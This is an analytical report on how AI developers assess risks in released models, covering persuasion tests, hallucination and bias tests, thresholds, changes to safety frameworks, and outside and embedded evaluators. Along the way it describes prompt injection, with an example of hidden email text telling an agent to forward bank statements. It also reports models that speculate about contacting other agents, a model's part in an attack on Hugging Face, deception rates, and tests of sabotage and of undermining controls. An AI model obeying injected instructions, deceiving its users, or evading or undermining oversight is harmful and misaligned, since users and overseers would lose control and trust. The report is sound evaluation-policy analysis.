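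These results indicate that developers can measure persuasion before release, although doing so takes thousands of participants and costs far more than an automated test. They also show why elicitation matters, since a developer that tests only the ordinary version of its model may seriously underestimate how persuasive a political campaign could make it with further training.

But neither experiment demonstrates severe harm. The participants had agreed to talk to an AI model and were paying attention, whereas a real campaign has to find people and hold their interest. People can also shift their answers on a survey scale without changing their vote. And if persuasiveness comes more from special training than from size, a threshold applied to a company's newest model would miss much of the danger, because a campaigner could train a smaller, freely available model to persuade.

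OpenAI's judgement that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm is therefore defensible on current evidence. Google's decision to keep a test still looks better, because the test would show if the evidence changed, and the threshold does not appear to have held back any of Google's models so far.

### Where GPT-4's other risk areas went

The weapons, cybersecurity and emergent-behaviour areas of the GPT-4 card became severe-risk categories, and acceleration reappeared as AI self-improvement. The table shows what happened to the other eight risk areas, drawing mainly on OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026.

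| Area in the GPT-4 card | What happened to it | Recent tests or publications |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Still tested | OpenAI uses conversations in which users reported a factual error |
| Harmful content | Still tested | OpenAI uses difficult real conversations; Anthropic uses single requests and longer exchanges |
| Bias | Still tested by Anthropic; absent from OpenAI's model-safety tests for Astra | Anthropic tests bias and political even-handedness; OpenAI tested for gender stereotypes in December 2025 |
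| Disinformation | Still tested by Anthropic; OpenAI relies on usage rules and monitoring | Anthropic tests influence operations and election integrity |
| Privacy | Divided among other headings | OpenAI tests whether agents leak data; Anthropic tests requests about tracking and surveillance |
| Interactions with other systems | Renamed and greatly expanded | Both test prompt injection and the safety of agents; OpenAI also tests contact between agents |
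| Economic impacts | Moved to other publications | OpenAI's GDPval; the Anthropic Economic Index |
| Overreliance | Renamed and narrowed | OpenAI tests emotional reliance; Anthropic tests user wellbeing |

OpenAI has changed its hallucination test so often that readers cannot use its system cards to track hallucination rates from GPT-4 to Astra. For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI used prompts typical of ordinary use and had another AI model check the answers against the web. With web browsing, the thinking version of the model had an error rate below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law and finance. For Astra, OpenAI used conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported.

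The newer test is harder, which helps OpenAI compare strong models, but its error rates do not show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. It also covers only mistakes that somebody caught. OpenAI argued in 2023 that the most dangerous errors are the ones users stop looking for, and neither test measures whether people still check the answers.

The meaning of overreliance has changed. In the GPT-4 system card, it mostly meant trusting wrong answers and losing skills. The current OpenAI test with the most similar name, emotional reliance, covers unhealthy attachment to the model. That is a real problem, but people can also rely too much on a model without being attached to it, as when a lawyer copies an invented citation into a court filing.

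OpenAI's test for gender bias is the clearest example of a test that disappeared. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI ran more than 600 conversations in which the user gave a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then asked for something like a fairytale. A second model checked whether the answers contained more harmful stereotypes for one gender than the other. GPT-5.2's thinking version did about as well as its predecessor. Nine months later, OpenAI's model-safety tests for Astra included nothing comparable. Anthropic still tests for bias, and found Opus 5.5 slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts, though this doesn't measure gender bias.

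Privacy risks have changed as models have gained new capabilities. GPT-4 could help someone identify a stranger by linking scattered facts. GPT-4o could process speech, so OpenAI trained it to refuse to identify people from their voices, and correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. Astra can act inside a user's email and files, and OpenAI now measures how often it leaks private data. In deliberately tricky office tasks, with the policy on asking for approval in place, Astra leaked private data in 4.5% of relevant tests and Sol in 8.8%.

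Developers now assess economic impacts more separately from the release process than they do the other harms in this section. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) compares AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, and the Anthropic Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for. Both provide much better evidence than GPT-4's system card, which contained only predictions about economic impacts. But neither company uses these results to decide whether to release a model, and it is hard to see what result could reasonably stop a release.

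### Prompt injection and agents that talk to each other

The area OpenAI called "interactions with other systems" has grown more than any other. In 2023 it covered one chemistry demonstration and the concern that banks might all follow the same advice. It now includes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise her email, and one message might contain an instruction in white text to forward her bank statements.

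The harm from a model obeying a hidden instruction is tied unusually closely to its capabilities. A model that can only write text might produce a bad summary, but one that can also send messages and spend money could make an expensive mistake.

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On OpenAI's internal tests of instructions hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. Even at Astra's rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a one in five chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working.

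Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, ran 1,810 attacks against the model with its safeguards on. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at the same scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. These figures are higher than an ordinary user's risk because Gray Swan selected the attacks for the test.

Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported. It did less well when the user was malicious. When tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

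OpenAI added tests of contact between agents after the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents had shared what they learned. In a sample of Sol's attempts at the hardest hacking challenges, 43% included speculation about whether other agents were around and whether the model could reach them, compared with under 4% for Astra. OpenAI acknowledged that its measurements leave out communication among agents working for the same user, although it had noticed such communication during internal testing.

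### Emotional reliance, mental health and younger users

OpenAI said in its August 2025 GPT-5 system card that it was still working on better tests for emotional distress. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, and published the first test results later that month. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted. One new test checks how the model responds to signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and another covers emotional reliance.

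The tests have since become more realistic. At first, OpenAI graded a model's final response in a prewritten conversation. For Astra, OpenAI had another AI model play a difficult user over a long conversation and graded every reply, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. For example, a chatbot might sensibly tell a lonely user that it is glad to talk, but fifty messages later agree that nobody else understands him. Astra did better than Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

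In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* introduced separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI trains its models not to take part in romantic role-play with these users or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. This partly answers Radsch's objection about children, though OpenAI treats it as age-appropriate behaviour rather than persuasion. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added another test, MentalHealthBench.

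OpenAI doesn't tie these harms to a level of capability. A model doesn't need advanced skills in science or coding to flatter a vulnerable person, and people became attached to much simpler chatbots. More capable models may make the problem worse by remembering more and sounding more human, but better judgement can also help them detect when someone is in trouble. Astra's results are some evidence that better judgement helps in this way, although OpenAI also trained it for these situations.

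Anthropic has also added model welfare, the question of whether an AI model might have experiences or interests of its own that people could harm. Anthropic links this question to capability, arguing that it becomes more pressing as models share more human qualities, such as planning and pursuing goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, wrote that the welfare assessment of Anthropic's November model contained few surprises.

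### A result without a threshold

A developer can publish a worrying score on any of these harms and still release the model without breaking any rule in its safety framework. OpenAI has some internal standard. It said that GPT-5.2 met its "safety launch requirements" on images related to self-harm, after staff found that the automated grader had wrongly marked some answers as failures, but it did not say what those requirements were. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for excessive flattery, OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, but it set no numerical threshold.

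OpenAI argues that a high threshold for severe harm ensures the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Everyday harms are also easier to correct than an epidemic. For example, OpenAI improved how ChatGPT responds to users in distress two months after launching GPT-5.

Fixed thresholds would also be awkward. The tests use conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI changes the conversations, graders and policies as models improve, so a 95% pass mark would mean something different each year. A developer could also meet a strict limit on harmful answers by making the model refuse more, which would hurt people who ask about medicines or abuse for good reasons. OpenAI tracks both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, and reports that Astra improved on both.

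The main counterargument is scale. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's thinking version was deceptive 1.6% of the time in real use, counting faults such as invented citations and overconfident answers. That was lower than for earlier models, but it would still mean 16,000 cases in every million. Few would do much damage, but the total damage could be large, and a framework built around single catastrophes has no category for it.

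Developers also release models that do worse than their predecessors in some respects. GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, did worse than its predecessor on a test of jailbreaks. OpenAI blamed part of the drop on grading errors and said it would investigate the rest for future updates. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance in longer conversations. Releasing them may have been sensible, since both models were better in other ways. But without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell how much worse a result would have had to be to change the decision.

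Developers sometimes act without a threshold. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted what they would refuse in high-risk areas. Mowshowitz thought this partly solved the problem.

The strong objections to pass marks don't apply to a promise to keep testing. OpenAI has to test for the tracked risks at every frontier release, but its framework doesn't require it to test for bias at all. It could commit to running a fixed set of tests for everyday harms on each major model, publishing the results beside the previous model's and explaining any that got worse. OpenAI would still decide for itself whether to release a model, but it would have had to run the bias test on Astra or explain why it had stopped.

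## How far outsiders can trust the assessments

Most of what outsiders know about these risks comes from the companies that sell the models. A developer chooses the tests, runs them, sets the thresholds, writes the report and usually decides who may check the result. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups compared the published documents to see how much an outsider could learn from them.

### What the comparisons found

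*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model's use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This may be partly because the researchers changed many indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

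Companies usually reported risk tests, but rarely in enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects real ability or training on the answers.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 demanding criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because AI risk management is young. But a company that copied the best practice of each competitor would have scored 54%, so most could do much better with methods that already exist.

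The frameworks' weakest areas included looking for unknown risks and stating how much risk the company would accept. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. The scores cover only what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

Reports on individual tests can also be vague. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives the example of claiming that a model scored "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were. A model that beats the average virologist needs very different safeguards from one that beats the average student.

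### Missing reports and changing models

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's explanation has some merit, since it had already published cards for stronger models. Google's is weaker, because people could use the experimental version. Each company decided for itself that its usual practice didn't apply. California's rule on transparency reports has since limited companies' freedom to make that decision.

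Even a report published on time may describe a different version of the model from the one people use. This can make a test stricter, as when OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, but it can also make the results out of date. The Alignment Research Center's negative result on GPT-4, for example, came from earlier versions than the one OpenAI released.

Models also change after release while keeping the same name. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines the safety reporting of nine providers, seven of which publish numerical safety results. Over 19 months, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of different systems. Google's cloud service offers names that always point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. Customers get improvements without changing their software, but someone who reads the safety results in January can't be sure they still apply in June. Providers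 could fix much of this by attaching an exact version label to every safety result and every model answer.

### Tests that models outgrow

Outside evaluators' tests can become saturated, just as developers' own tests do. If people solve 30 of 50 tasks and a model solves 49, the test shows that the model is better than people, but not how much better, or whether the next model is twice as capable.

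In October 2026, Apollo Research tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon for its ability to sabotage AI research. The model scored above the human baselines and close to the maximum, which left Apollo less confident that it knew the limits of the model's abilities. The tests could not show that Argon was harmless, as they could have for a weak model.

When tests become too easy, developers write harder ones or rely on other evidence, as Anthropic did when Claude Mythos 5 outgrew most of its research tasks. Both responses are sensible, but they make the assessment harder to check. Readers can't compare a model's score on a new test with the scores of older models, and the developer has to choose a new threshold, as OpenAI did for its newer biology tests.

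### Thresholds that change without notice

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader of the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

A reader who relied on developers' own accounts of how their commitments had changed would miss 64% of the changes. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment that changed counts as identifying the change. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

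Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024. Google later removed the number and the dates, leaving only a comparison with "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Outsiders lost the one figure they could have used to argue that a model had crossed the threshold. Google may have had good reasons to drop it, since it was only an example and a doubling of progress would be hard to measure. Zhu's data don't show whether Google made the change because its models were approaching the threshold.

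OpenAI made a similar change to its promises about outside scrutiny. In 2023 it committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". Its 2025 framework leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and its list of 12 changes does not include this one.

Anthropic has the best record of showing its edits. It is the only developer that publishes redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every change, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions. It published none for version 3.0, its largest revision. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made alone, but it clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes.

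Zhu's exact percentages deserve some caution. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and all the other coders were versions of Claude, made by one of the companies in the study. They agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether the developer had announced it. The main pattern held when different Claude models coded a sample.

California requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, but neither requires a list of every commitment that changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that it was too early to assess in detail what the new transparency laws would achieve. In the five revisions that Zhu could compare from after California's law took effect, developers failed to identify 67% of changes, compared with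 60% in the three revisions from before. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend, but they show no sign of improvement.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research. It based this partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

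METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Anthropic was probably right, but someone who read only its report had little reason to think so.

Developers sometimes keep the evidence behind an assessment secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

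That is a plausible reason, because details of how a company speeds up AI research could help its competitors do the same. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, though. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its spring assessment of four companies, by contrast, METR reported that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

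### What outside testers add

Outside testers bring their own methods and have less to gain from a launch. SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI then fixed, and the UK AI Security Institute got more worrying results from GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI did. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, those tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work, and hacking.

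*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. A card's report that experts found no serious problem is stronger evidence if they had three months rather than three days, and if they could switch off the model's refusals.

Outside testers often complain of having too little time. In April 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. OpenAI disputed the suggestion that it was compromising on safety, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

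More time before launch would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during development. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that an outsider who sees only the model can't check, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and how quickly staff respond.

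### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, after a summer of security breaches, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, but the two companies have since interpreted "employee-like" very differently.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such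 as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. This is a clear improvement on the August risk report, when Anthropic had the right to block METR's review.

However, for METR's assessment of research speed, published three weeks later, Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, rather than only narrow categories of it. Outsiders should therefore check the terms of each assessment rather than assume that the general announcement covers them all.

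On 16 November, OpenAI assigned specific jobs to four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

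Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment and will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full report.

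The table compares these arrangements with more familiar kinds of outside testing.

| Evaluator | Access | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before and after release, sometimes with safeguards off | Too little to finish its monitoring tests on GPT-6 Astra | Has published its own reports, including one on Claude Mythos 5 |
| SecureBio, before the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra | Several versions, including one without safeguards | 18 days | Published its own report |
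| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Ongoing | No veto; redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with selected tests and records | Six weeks | One report, on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

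The rule on staff interviews may limit Apollo more than the redactions do. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a month, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions.

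Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought, correctly on the published terms, that it fell short of Altman's promise.

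*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers and evaluators agree on access before a review begins, and that evaluators see what the developer's senior staff would see when doing similar work. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to this. OpenAI's arrangement leaves more to be decided during the review, so the company can refuse access just as an assessor nears a problem.

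Outside assessors can have access without being independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

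METR's published work partly answers the first charge. METR called one of Anthropic's reports far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and it exposed the miscounted survey response. The charge about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also notes that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

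### Whether a developer can assess itself

A company's assessment of its own model can be wrong even if nobody lies. A company with a finished model must make many judgements, such as how long to keep trying to draw out an ability and when to call a result unclear. If it leans slightly towards release each time, the combined error could be large even though each decision looks reasonable. It can also choose what to disclose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, and recommends outside audits as one remedy.

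*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defends developers' own reports. It concedes that a company could understate its risks if nobody can check them, but argues that the company has only a weak incentive to mislead because regulators can later use the written record against it. That prospect deters clear falsehoods better than vague or selective statements, which a regulator would struggle to prove wrong.

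Developers do publish unfavourable findings about their own models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity after pausing some of its training, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. These cases rule out the most cynical view, that companies will always find a way to assess their own models favourably.

The worrying results that companies publish are only limited evidence that their assessments are accurate. A Critical rating for hacking is a warning, but customers can also take it as a sign that the model is very powerful, and OpenAI released Astra two days later. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example because OpenAI gave up a launch. Outsiders know from this that OpenAI was willing to act on its tests, but they don't know how good the tests were. They also don't know how many worrying results companies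 never mentioned.

Outsiders can trust a developer more when it reports that a model can do something dangerous than when it concludes that the model can't, or that its safeguards are good enough. A developer that reports a dangerous ability usually has evidence of the model using it, and the admission creates extra work for the developer. The developer benefits from the more reassuring conclusions, so outsiders have more reason to want independent support for them.

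A reassuring conclusion can also mislead when the developer sincerely believes it. When OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to complete attacks on hardened targets, it did not know that the model was already taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. More honesty in the system card would not have helped, but an assessor with access to the company's monitoring could at least have asked why the monitoring did not cover those tests.
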